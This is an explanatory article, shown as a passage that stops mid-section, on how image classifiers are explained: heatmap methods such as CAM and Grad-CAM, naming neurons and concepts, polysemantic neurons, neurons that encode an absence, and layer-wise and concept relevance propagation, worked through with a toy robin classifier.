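# Explaining image classifiers by concept, location and cause

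## What an image classifier computes and what a heatmap leaves out

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as "robin" or "school bus". Nearly all image classifiers are now neural networks, which perform long chains of arithmetic using millions of weights learned from labelled pictures. Programmers don't write a rule for recognising robins, so there is no rule to check when the classifier labels a red mitten on a fence "robin".

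The usual way to explain an image classifier's decision is with a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the pixels that mattered most for a given class. Methods that produce only one such overlay per class are called saliency methods. They remain common, and newer systems build on them. For example, *SketchXplain* (2026), which explains classifications with sketches, locates each feature with a version of a heatmap technique from 2016. Heatmaps show only where the important pixels are. In the last few years, several methods have also tried to identify which feature the classifier detected there and how much it affected the decision.

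### From pixels to a score

The classic design is the convolutional network. Its first layer holds a few dozen small grids of weights, called filters. The network slides each filter across the image, and at every position it multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. A high sum means that the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The sums from all positions form a new grid, the activation map, in which negative values usually become zero (an operation called ReLU). Each later layer applies its own filters to the maps from the layer before, so early filters respond to edges and colours and later ones to things like fur or wheels. Explanation research, including *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025), often calls a feature detector together with its map a "neuron", while engineers call it a "channel".

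*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a network that explanation papers still use as a test subject. He, Zhang and colleagues trained it on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The network takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and its first layer produces 64 activation maps of 112 by 112 cells. The last convolutional layer produces 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 cells. Each of these cells corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels in the image, though its value depends on a wider area.

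Average pooling replaces each map with its mean, leaving 2,048 numbers that carry no information about position. A linear layer then computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, by multiplying each number by a weight specific to that class and adding the products. Finally, softmax turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results.

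As a toy example, suppose a bird classifier has only three neurons in its last convolutional layer, each with a two-by-two map and a known meaning. In a real network, nobody supplies the meanings. The table below lists each map's top row first, then its bottom row.

| Neuron | Activation map | Pooled value | Weight for "robin" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red breast | [4, 0; 0, 0] | 1 | 3 | 3 |
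| Beak | [0, 2; 0, 0] | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Branch | [0, 0; 4, 4] | 2 | −1 | −2 |

The logit for "robin" is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. The breast is at the top left, the beak is at the top right, and a branch runs along the bottom. The branch neuron has the largest pooled value because the branch fills two cells, but its weight is negative, so it lowers the logit. Such a weight could arise if the training photographs with a lot of branch mostly showed other birds.

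### How a heatmap comes about

Everything that happens after the last maps in this design is averaging, weighting and adding, and the order of those steps makes no difference to the result. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, put that fact to use. Instead of averaging each map and then applying the weights, they applied the weights first and added the maps cell by cell:

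M(x, y) = Σ_k w_k · A_k(x, y)

Here A_k(x, y) is the activation of neuron k at position (x, y), w_k is that neuron's weight for the class, and M is the Class Activation Map. For the toy robin, the top-left cell is 3 × 4 = 12, the top-right cell is 2 × 2 = 4, and each bottom cell is −1 × 4 = −4. The map is [12, 4; −4, −4], and its mean, 2, equals the logit. (Zhou and colleagues write pooling as a sum rather than a mean, so in their notation the logit is the map's total.) Software then stretches the grid to the size of the photograph and colours it. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below.

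The trick needs a network that ends in average pooling and a single linear layer. To apply it to older networks Zhou and colleagues had to cut off the final layers and retrain, which in most cases cost one or two percentage points of accuracy. A year later Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction. Their method does not read the weights off the last layer. It measures them through the gradient, that is, the rate at which the logit y changes when the activation in one cell rises slightly:

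α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k · A_k)

Z is the number of cells in a map, and L is the heatmap. In the toy network, raising one "red breast" cell by 1 raises the pooled value by a quarter and the logit by three quarters, so α is 0.75 for that neuron. It is 0.5 for the beak neuron and −0.25 for the branch neuron. The weighted sum is [3, 1; −1, −1], and ReLU turns it into [3, 1; 0, 0]. This is the Class Activation Map divided by four, with negative values set to zero. Since the software rescales the colours, the viewer sees the same picture as for [12, 4; 0, 0].

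When a network has several layers above the feature maps, the heatmap's average need not equal the logit. Selvaraju and colleagues call their weight a "partial linearization" of those layers, an approximation that holds for small changes around the current activations.

The method removes negative values from the map because cells with those values probably belong to other classes in the picture. In tests on ImageNet pictures, keeping them raised the method's error in locating objects from about 60 to 75 per cent. But locating an object is a different task from explaining the classifier's score. In the toy example, the full map averages 2, which is the logit, while the map without negative values averages 4 and no longer shows that the branch lowered the score by two points.

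Other saliency methods compute heatmaps differently. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which works on pixels directly. It starts from a baseline image, usually black, and fades in the real picture along a straight line. It credits each pixel with its change in value times the average gradient along the way. The credits add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the picture and the baseline. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) needs no access to the network's interior. It covers the picture with many random masks, one at a time, records the class score for each, and sets a pixel's importance to the average score over the masks that left it visible.

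Class Activation Maps and Grad-CAM both assume that a convolutional network preserves location, so that the top-left cell of a map comes from around the top left of the picture. This assumption is less justified for the other main design, the vision transformer. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into square patches and turned each into a token, a list of numbers, with a code for the patch's position added in. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in patches of 16 by 16 gives 196 tokens, and the model adds one more, called the class token. In every layer, self-attention mixes each token with all the others, however far apart they are. At the end, a linear layer computes the logits from the class token alone.

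A vision transformer has patch tokens where a convolutional network has activation maps. Kuroki and Yamasaki lay the tokens back out in a grid and treat the result as a set of activation maps. But after a dozen rounds of mixing, the top-left token may no longer represent the top left of the picture. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) say that transformers lack inherent spatial correspondence, and they limit their located explanations to convolutional networks.

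### What a bright region leaves open

Knowing which part of an image influenced a classifier is sometimes enough to find a fault in it. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from a popular search engine. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the researchers concluded that the classifier had learned a gender stereotype. After they balanced the training pictures and retrained, the heatmaps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves, and the new classifier did well on a balanced test set.

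This is a good result for heatmaps, but the heatmaps did not identify gender. A bright patch over a face could equally indicate a detector for long hair, make-up or age. The researchers guessed that the concept was gender, apparently correctly, and had the means to act on that guess. Kuroki and Yamasaki complain more generally that the meaning of a highlighted region "is left to the user's interpretation".

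In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) computed a heatmap for a photograph that a network had classified as a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The head was brightest, especially the black eye and a red stripe. A viewer cannot tell from this whether the network relied on the colour of the eye and stripe, their shape, or both, or how much the head counted compared with the feathers. Comparing species does not help much either, because the heatmaps highlighted the head or upper body of almost every bird the researchers examined.

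Their method extends layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that passes the class score backwards through the network, to give each neuron its own heatmap and total relevance. For the flicker, the most relevant feature was the dotted texture of the plumage, which lies mostly on the torso. A viewer of the ordinary heatmap would have guessed that the head mattered most. The two findings are compatible because a texture that covers a large area can have low relevance at every pixel and still have a higher total than a small bright spot.

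The researchers found something similar with a network that estimates age from faces. It placed three people in three different age groups, and the heatmap highlighted the eye region each time. The explanations for individual neurons differed. They identified large irises and round eyes for the child, more visible white of the eye and more apparent eyebrows for the adult in their late twenties, and wrinkles around the eyes for the person over sixty. The researchers chose these labels by looking at the example images that went with each neuron, and they say that the names for the bird rest on their subjective understanding.

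A Class Activation Map sums the contributions of all neurons in each cell, and even a sharper map would not let us recover the separate contributions from the total. In the toy classifier, we can replace the "red breast" neuron with two neurons that both respond in the top-left cell: one for red colour, with activation 2 and weight 3, and one for a rounded outline, with activation 3 and weight 2. The cell's value is still 6 + 6 = 12, so the heatmap is the same. If we then raise the activation for red to 6 and change the weight for the outline to −2, the value is again 18 − 6 = 12, although the rounded outline is now evidence against "robin". Achtibat and colleagues describe heatmaps in general as many internal processes superimposed in one image.

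### What, where and why

In *WWW*, Ahn, Kim and Kim (2024) use journalism's five Ws to describe what is missing. They argue that a useful explanation of a classifier needs three of them: what, where and why. In their method, "what" is the name of the feature that a neuron detects, although they first define it more loosely as "the nature of the decision or outcome". "Where" is the region of the image that affects the decision, and "why" covers the factors behind the decision, which in practice means a score for each neuron's contribution.

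The paper then sorts earlier work by the question it addresses. Saliency methods deal mainly with "where". Methods that break a layer's activity into a few recurring patterns deal mainly with "why", because they can measure how much each pattern matters to a class, but they often leave the patterns unnamed. A third line of research deals with "what" by naming neurons, but each name describes what a neuron responds to in general, over a whole collection of images, not what it responds to in the picture being explained. The paper's comparison table grades three earlier methods, and none of them does well on all three questions. The table omits Concept Relevance Propagation, which already showed where a concept appears in a single picture and how much it matters, using example images instead of names.

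Naming used to take the most work, because it relied on images in which people had marked concepts pixel by pixel. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) changed that by introducing CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that output vectors in the same space. CLIP's training data consisted of 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. Given a batch of N images and their N texts, training raises the cosine similarity (how nearly two vectors point the same way) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones.

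CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a robin" and choosing the closest. It matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. CLIP is also useful for explanations because the phrases don't have to name classes. For example, researchers can collect the images that activate a neuron most strongly and find the words CLIP places closest to them.

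Elisha and colleagues turn the three questions into requirements for an explanation. For a given image and class, an explanation must include, for every concept (a feature a person can recognise, such as "floppy ears"), a representation of the concept inside the network, a map of where it appears in the image, and a score for how much it contributed to that class. All three must belong to the same concept and the same decision. Pairing a concept name from one method with a heatmap from another would not meet these requirements, because nothing would link the name to the highlighted region.

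For the toy bird, a joint explanation would have three lines: red breast, top left, +3; beak, top right, +1; branch, along the bottom, −2. The numbers add up to the logit, and the explanation includes the branch again. It is less clear how much the numbers explain. Ahn and colleagues treat them as the "why", while Elisha and colleagues more modestly call them attribution scores. The +3 comes from a rule for dividing up the logit. It does not settle whether the classifier would still output "robin" if someone painted the breast brown, because a change to the picture passes through every layer below the maps and may also change the activations of the other two neurons.

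## What counts as a concept and how it gets a name

The three neurons in the toy bird classifier were given meanings in advance, but the numbers inside a trained network are unlabeled. To claim that the network detected a beak in a photograph, a researcher must first choose which numbers to interpret and then name what makes them rise.

### Neurons, directions and dictionaries

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines the unit to explain as any part of a network that gives one number per input and can have a meaning of its own. In practice, researchers mostly use single neurons, directions, or the entries of a learned dictionary.

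A single neuron is the easiest choice because the network already contains it. To get one number per image, researchers take the mean or the maximum of its activation map.

A direction assigns a weight to every neuron in a layer, and its value for an image is the weighted sum of their activations. A direction with weights of 0.6 for "red breast", 0.8 for "beak" and 0 for "branch" has a value of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 for the toy photograph (pooled values 1, 0.5 and 2). One might call that direction "front of a bird". A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

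TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim and colleagues published in 2018, finds a direction for a concept that the user has picked beforehand. Suppose the concept is stripes. The user collects striped pictures and random ones, runs both sets through the network as far as some chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface, and the concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to it, on the striped side. TCAV then measures how fast the logit for a class, say "zebra", changes as the activations move a small step along v:

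S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) stands for the layer's activations on image x, and h for the rest of the network up to the "zebra" logit. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S is positive. Any two sets of pictures yield some direction, so the user also runs the procedure with random pictures in place of the striped ones, and discards a concept if its scores do not differ reliably from the scores for random pictures.

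The score describes a class, not a particular photograph. In the toy classifier, everything after pooling is linear, so the gradient is (3, 2, −1) for every image, and S for "front of a bird" is always 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4. The TCAV score for "robin" would therefore be 1 even on photographs of empty fences. In lower layers of a real network, the gradient varies between photographs, but it still measures how the output would change with slightly more of the concept, not how much of the concept the photograph contains.

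To build a dictionary, nobody has to pick a concept. An algorithm learns many directions at once, in such a way that a sum of a few of them comes close to any set of activations a that the layer produces:

a ≈ Σ_j u_j · d_j

Each d_j is an entry in the dictionary, and u_j is the amount of that entry in the current image or patch. Matrix factorisation finds the entries and amounts together by splitting a large table of activations into two smaller tables. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to output the amounts, with a penalty that keeps most of them at zero. Neither method names the entries.

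InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Researchers had catalogued neurons in its early layers that respond to curves at various angles, but some angles were missing. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find further curve detectors that filled gaps in the series. The autoencoder also split some neurons with several meanings into cleaner parts. But the dictionary a sparse autoencoder produces depends on how it is trained. According to the blog post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that made dictionaries for the same language model reported different results.

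### Does one neuron mean one thing?

If a single neuron represents a single concept, explanations become much simpler, because a researcher can switch off that neuron and see what changes. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) switched off neuron 39 of a ResNet-50, which responds to cats' eyes, and accuracy fell mainly for the feline classes. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* (2021) reported that most neurons in a large version of CLIP were readily interpretable. One responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. However, it is not obvious whether a neuron that responds to both the animal and the character represents one concept or two.

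The best-known evidence against treating single neurons as concepts is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. An explanation that always labeled this neuron "cat face" would be wrong whenever the neuron responded to a car.

Superposition is the usual explanation for such neurons. A network needs more features than it has neurons, so it stores them as directions that are nearly at right angles. Features that seldom occur in the same picture can then share neurons with little interference. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that a neuron can have several meanings even when there are enough neurons for every feature. For example, a layer of two neurons might store only two features, fur as (1, 1) and wheels as (1, −1). These directions are exactly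 at right angles, so the features don't interfere, yet the first neuron responds to both.

Several neurons can also share a single feature. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) therefore analyzes groups of neurons. It defines a neuron's concept as the set of image patches that activate it most, clusters those patches by similarity, and groups neurons whose clusters resemble one another.

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that the field had misread much of this evidence. Cammarata, who had co-written the 2020 paper that made neuron 4e:55 famous, re-examined its pictures and concluded that the neuron detects a V shape shared by a cat's face and the front of a car. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for foxes and pool tables, but not for a Dobermann's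 face or a snail's shell. A 30 October revision, described in Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, clarifies that the neuron does detect cats and cars, by the V they share.

The essay, excerpted at length in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, counts more than a hundred InceptionV1 neurons that detect a pose or shape across different kinds of object. Cammarata thinks that when a neuron does have several meanings, they usually grew out of one another. In a language model, for example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

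Cammarata's percentages all come from language models. In the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's range, counted separately) appear to have one main job, and about another 7 per cent to have two related jobs. In 2023, Cammarata managed to interpret 1.7 per cent of the neurons in the much older GPT-2 XL, and now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500.

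Other work on language models supports this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary neurons describe a computation about as sparsely as the entries of a sparse autoencoder do. Based on this, they built a method for tracing circuits, the chains of components behind a particular behaviour, directly through the neurons.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The blogger thezvi adds that the two figures in the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent are not directly comparable.

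The new evidence on image classifiers comes from reinterpreting neurons in one network from 2014, so the 90 per cent figure should not be assumed to hold for a ResNet-50. The reinterpretation is persuasive because the label "V shape" lets us predict that the neuron will fire for the corner of a pool table, whereas "cat or car" does not. But "V shape" is less helpful to the person reading the explanation, who probably wanted to know whether the classifier had detected a cat.

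### How researchers find the words

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, was the first widely used way of naming neurons automatically. It relies on Broden, a collection of pictures in which people have marked about 1,200 concepts pixel by pixel. The method runs all the pictures through the network, enlarges each activation map to the size of its picture, and keeps only the area where the neuron's activation exceeds a high threshold. It then compares that area with the marked area for every concept:

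IoU(k, c) = |A_k ∩ M_c| / |A_k ∪ M_c|

A_k is the set of pixels, over the whole collection, where neuron k is active, and M_c is the set of pixels marked with concept c. Their intersection over union (IoU) is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share no pixels. The neuron is named after the concept with the highest IoU. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 pixels, 80 pixels are marked "beak", and 60 are in both sets. The IoU for "beak" is 60 / 120 = 0.5. If 400 pixels are marked "bird", including all 100 active ones, the IoU for "bird" is 100 / 400 = 0.25. "Bird" scores lower, even though it covers every pixel where the neuron is active, because it also covers 300 pixels where the neuron is inactive.

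One word is often not enough to describe a neuron, so in 2020 Mu and Andreas extended the method to short logical formulas, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog", which can describe a neuron with more than one meaning. Both versions can only use concepts that somebody has already marked. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) removes that restriction. The user supplies lists of words, such as one of objects and one of colours, and a segmentation model labels each pixel with the best-fitting word from each list. The paper's method also divides a neuron's activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and searches for the formula of up to three concepts that best matches each range.

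La Rosa and Gilpin tried this on 512 neurons of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. The machine-made masks did about as well as human ones. For the weakest activations the average IoU was 0.212, against 0.219 with human masks, and for the strongest it was 0.079, against 0.070. Both figures for the strongest range are low. On average only about a fifth of a neuron's strongest activations fell inside the regions that its label described. (The higher figures for weak activations needn't mean that those are easier to interpret, since a broad label will overlap a large area more or less by default.)

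Other methods do not use masks. MILAN, by Hernandez and colleagues, uses a trained captioning model to write a free-form description of the image regions that most activate a neuron. It favours descriptions that fit these regions better than they fit images in general, which discourages vague captions such as "animal".

CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng, needs only a collection of unlabelled pictures and a list of words, typically the 3,000 or so most common. CLIP scores every picture against every word, which gives each word a column of numbers, one per picture. A neuron's activations on the same pictures form another column, and the method gives the neuron the word whose column matches best. This is flexible and takes little compute, but it compares whole pictures. If cows nearly always stand on grass in the collection, a detector for grass and a detector for cows will have similar columns.

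FALCON, by Kalibhat and colleagues, addresses part of that problem by contrasting the images that activate a neuron most strongly with similar images that activate it weakly. It takes candidate phrases for the first group from 400 million captioned pictures, then removes those that also fit the second group, such as "grass" when grass appears in both.

### Two ways for a name to be wrong

A neuron may be a consistent detector with the wrong label, as neuron 4e:55 was for years if Cammarata is right. Researchers can then look for a better name. Other neurons may have no single function, so any name for them is misleading, even if it fits the pictures someone inspected. A low score does not distinguish between these cases. With a vocabulary of objects, Network Dissection would probably find no good match for either a V-shape detector or a neuron that responds to nothing in particular.

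Ji and colleagues try to deal with the two problems separately. They first divide the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations over the whole image collection by the median. A selective neuron is barely active on most images and very active on a few, so its ratio is high. When the ratio is low, even the images that activate the neuron most are barely above its typical level, and the researchers do not name it. A high ratio does not guarantee a single meaning, because a neuron that fired only for cats and cars would also have one. So for each remaining neuron, they crop its top 20 images to the most active region, cluster the crops, and use CLIP to propose two names per cluster.

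Every name so far is based on pictures that strongly activate the neuron, and people usually check a name by looking at such pictures and saying whether it fits. Oikarinen and colleagues use a small example to show why that is not enough. A neuron responds to pets, and the test collection has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table compares four possible names.

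| Name | Share of activating pictures that fit the name | Share of pictures fitting the name that activate the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who sees only the three activating pictures will accept "animal" as readily as "pet", because they haven't seen the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which are animals but don't activate the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the name as a prediction of when the neuron will fire, and call the first column recall. The second column is precision, which has the opposite weakness, since it gives full marks to "dog" and "cat" even though those names are too narrow.

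Oikarinen and colleagues used this example to derive two sanity checks for any score that rates names. The missing-labels test randomly deletes half of a neuron's correct labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test randomly adds wrong labels to the correct ones until the total doubles, which makes the concept too broad. A sound score should drop in both tests. They applied the checks to 18 scores, using real neurons from vision and language models as well as simulated ones. A score passed if it dropped for more than 90 per cent of neurons in every test.

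Only five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall did not drop for any neuron when the researchers added wrong labels. Precision dropped for only 46 per cent of real neurons when they deleted correct labels. A variant of correlation common in work on language models also failed. It draws half its sample from the neuron's top activations, so it behaves much like recall.

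Failures occur mainly when neurons fire rarely. Suppose a neuron fires on 10 of 10,000 pictures and its label applies to exactly those 10. If the label is then wrongly added to 10 more pictures, plain accuracy falls only from 100 to 99.9 per cent, because the 9,980 pictures that neither activate the neuron nor carry the label dominate the score. IoU ignores those pictures and falls from 1 to 0.5. This difference matters in practice because many neurons fire rarely, and sparse autoencoders are designed to produce units that do.

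Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on neurons with known meanings, such as those in a classifier's last layer, each of which stands for one class. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct names above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation was highest at 0.88, and recall reached 0.67. Precision had failed a sanity check but reached 0.80, almost the same as IoU at 0.81. The checks are therefore a minimum requirement and predict only roughly how useful a score will be.

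### Making pictures to test a name

In the last step of their method, Ji and colleagues use an image generator to make new pictures from each proposed name, then run these through the network. The activation rate is the share of new pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99 per cent of the real pictures did. One neuron in a ResNet-18 had two candidate names. The activation rate was 98 per cent for pictures of a "curly dense coat" and 26 per cent for pictures of "small round beards", so the second name was probably wrong.

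On a ResNet-50, the names from this method reached an average activation rate of 86 per cent. CLIP-Dissect reached 58 per cent with the same vocabulary, and Network Dissection, MILAN and FALCON reached around 45. The claimed gain of about 1.5 times over the previous best comes partly from selection, because the method discards names that score below the initial average and then recomputes the average from the rest. Without this verification step, the rate is 73 per cent, or about 1.26 times that of CLIP-Dissect. In the final layer, where the correct names are known, the two methods perform almost equally well.

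Another problem is that the activation rate, the second column of the pet table, measures only the share of pictures fitting a name that activate the neuron. Pictures of dogs would activate the pet neuron every time, so "dog" would get a perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues raise this objection to tests with generated pictures in general, because such tests never show what else the neuron responds to. Ji and colleagues present their more detailed names as an advantage. Their method gives "short dense coat" for a neuron in a vision transformer where CLIP-Dissect and WWW may offer only "dog". A high activation rate is good evidence that short dense coats activate that neuron, but the neuron may respond to much more.

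Generated pictures can also differ from the ones the network was trained on. The method's activation rate fell to 75 per cent on a classifier for satellite images because the generator's pictures differ from real aerial views in perspective and texture, as the researchers' examples show.

### Neurons that fire when something is missing

The images that activate a neuron most strongly cannot show what would have switched it off. In the toy classifier, the branch lowers the logit for "robin" by two points, but few of the highest-scoring robin photographs would contain branches, so a viewer would never suspect that branches mattered. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of suppression in neurons throughout a network. It defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the image lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron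 has a negative weight from a detector for that concept, and another source of activation, often a detector for a different concept, keeps it active when the first is absent.

To find out whether trained classifiers contain such neurons, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated each neuron in the last layer most. They pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner and measured the activation again. Some patches were random, some came from the images that activated the neuron most, and some from those that activated it least. These are the average activations:

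| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In the two convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50, the least activating patches removed most of the activation, and random patches removed very little. The result for the vision transformer was less clear, because a random patch accounted for 0.04 of the total drop of 0.10.

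The "AND NOT" in compositional labels does not capture this. A label such as "dog AND NOT snout" means that the neuron's active area tends not to overlap with snouts, which could be true even if snouts have no effect on the neuron. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches showing the concepts that such labels exclude, the activation in VGG19 was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches on the same neurons.

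The features that suppress a neuron often belong to a class similar to the one that activates it. In ResNet-50, a neuron that matters for "Border collie" responds to features of that breed, and features of the Leonberger, a much larger long-haired dog, suppress it. A name based on the images that activate the neuron most would include only the collie. To find the suppressing features, Hesse and colleagues search for the images that activate a neuron least, before ReLU turns negative values into zero. They also compute heatmaps for a class on pictures of other classes, where the suppressing features are present.

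A network can treat the absence of a feature as evidence, and overlooking this caused errors in an experiment with photographs of skin lesions. The researchers added a coloured patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one, and the network learned to rely on the patch. A standard remedy penalises the network during training if the heatmap for "benign" highlights the patch. With this remedy, the network classified only 17 per cent of malignant images correctly when the researchers added patches to them. It no longer took a patch as evidence for "benign", but it still took the lack of one as evidence for "malignant". When the researchers also penalised the patch's negative effect on "malignant", accuracy on these images rose to 43 per cent. On images without patches, the network became as accurate, on average, as one trained without them.

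## Where a concept is present and where it counts

Correctly naming a neuron's concept does not show where the neuron detected it in a particular photograph, or how that detection affected the classification. A presence map shows where the network detects a concept, whether or not it affected the decision. A relevance map shows where that detection counted for or against a particular class.

The simplest presence map is the neuron's activation map. In the toy bird classifier, the branch neuron's activation map is [0, 0; 4, 4] for every class, but its relevance map depends on the class. For "robin", where the neuron's weight is −1, the relevance map is [0, 0; −1, −1]. For a class "nest" with a weight of 2, it would be [0, 0; 2, 2]. For "school bus" with a weight of 0, it would be zero everywhere, even though the network detects the branch just as strongly.

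### Detected but not used

In the toy classifier, a neuron's relevance map is its activation map times a constant. Deeper networks have more steps between the neuron and the output, so the same response can count toward the output in one part of the picture and not in another. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) studies this in object detectors, which draw a box around each object and classify it. One neuron in the detector YOLOv6 responds to the spotted skin of giraffes. In a photograph of several giraffes, its activation map was bright on all of them, but its relevance map for one box was concentrated on the giraffe in that box.

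They also measured how well each kind of map shows a network's use of the background. For each neuron, they computed what fraction of the map lay outside the object's box. They then disturbed the background with noise or flat colours and recorded how much the neuron's relevance changed. If the map is accurate, the two numbers should be close. The typical gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.40 for activation maps and 0.17 for relevance maps traced back to the pixels. Activation maps were nearly as good at ranking neurons by their use of the background (a correlation of 0.66 in YOLOv6, against 0.71 for relevance maps), so their main error was overestimating it. The comparison somewhat favours relevance maps, because both kinds of map are judged against a change in relevance.

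A neuron's activation map and relevance map can peak in different places. Achtibat and colleagues examined two neurons in the first layer of a network that classifies birds, both of which respond strongly to green. In a picture with green and yellow areas, both neurons' activation maps were strong on the green. The highest relevance was also on a green patch for one neuron, but on yellow feathers for the other. This is because the first neuron has negative weights for red and the second has negative weights for blue. Only the second therefore responds well to yellow, which on a screen is a mixture of red and green.

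Activation maps are also coarse, and enlarging one to the size of the photograph blurs it. A highlighted block may get its value from pixels outside it, because the area of the image that can affect a cell, called its receptive field, can cover most or all of the picture late in a network.

Achtibat and colleagues avoid the enlargement by tracing the activation back through the layers to individual pixels. They black out pixels that score below 40 per cent of the maximum. For one neuron, the example images included a bird with a red dot on its head and a power drill with a blue spark. The researchers admit that these details distracted them. The traced maps instead highlighted stripes on the bird's breast and hair-like sparks beside the drill.

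### Passing the score backwards

Tracing a value back requires a rule for dividing it among the inputs that produced it. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides it in proportion to what each input put in. Let a unit be a single cell of an activation map, or a single number in a layer without maps. During classification, unit j multiplies each input a_i by a weight w_ij and adds up the products:

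z_ij = a_i · w_ij

z_j = Σ_i z_ij

Afterwards, the method starts from the logit of the chosen class and works its way down. If unit j has relevance R_j, its input i receives

R_(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

The relevance of unit i is the sum of what it receives from the units it feeds into. The shares z_ij / z_j add to 1, so every layer has the same total relevance as the layer above, a property called conservation. ReLU steps pass relevance through unchanged, and a unit whose output is zero receives none.

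In the toy classifier, the logit for "robin" is 2, the sum of 3, 1 and −2. The red breast neuron's share is 3/2, so it receives 3/2 × 2 = 3. The beak neuron receives 1 and the branch neuron −2. The next step down is the averaging. All of the red breast neuron's pooled value came from one cell, and the branch neuron's came equally from two, which gives these relevance maps:

| Neuron | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Total |
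|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red breast | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Beak | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Branch | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| All neurons | 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The bottom row is the ordinary heatmap, and it equals the weighted sum that Grad-CAM computes before it removes negative values.

Conservation fixes the total but not how to divide it. Giving 2 to the beak neuron and nothing to the others would also conserve the logit. The proportional rule has a better justification in the last layer, where everything is additive, because each neuron's relevance is exactly what the logit would lose if that neuron's activation fell to zero. This no longer holds in general further down, where there are ReLU steps in between. Real networks also lose a little of the total, because many units add a fixed number, the bias, to their sum, and the bias's share isn't passed to any input.

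### One concept at a time

Ordinary relevance propagation merges the relevance of all neurons on the way down, so it ends with a single heatmap. Concept Relevance Propagation adds a mask. At a chosen layer, it keeps the relevance of one neuron, sets that of all the others to zero, and continues down to the pixels:

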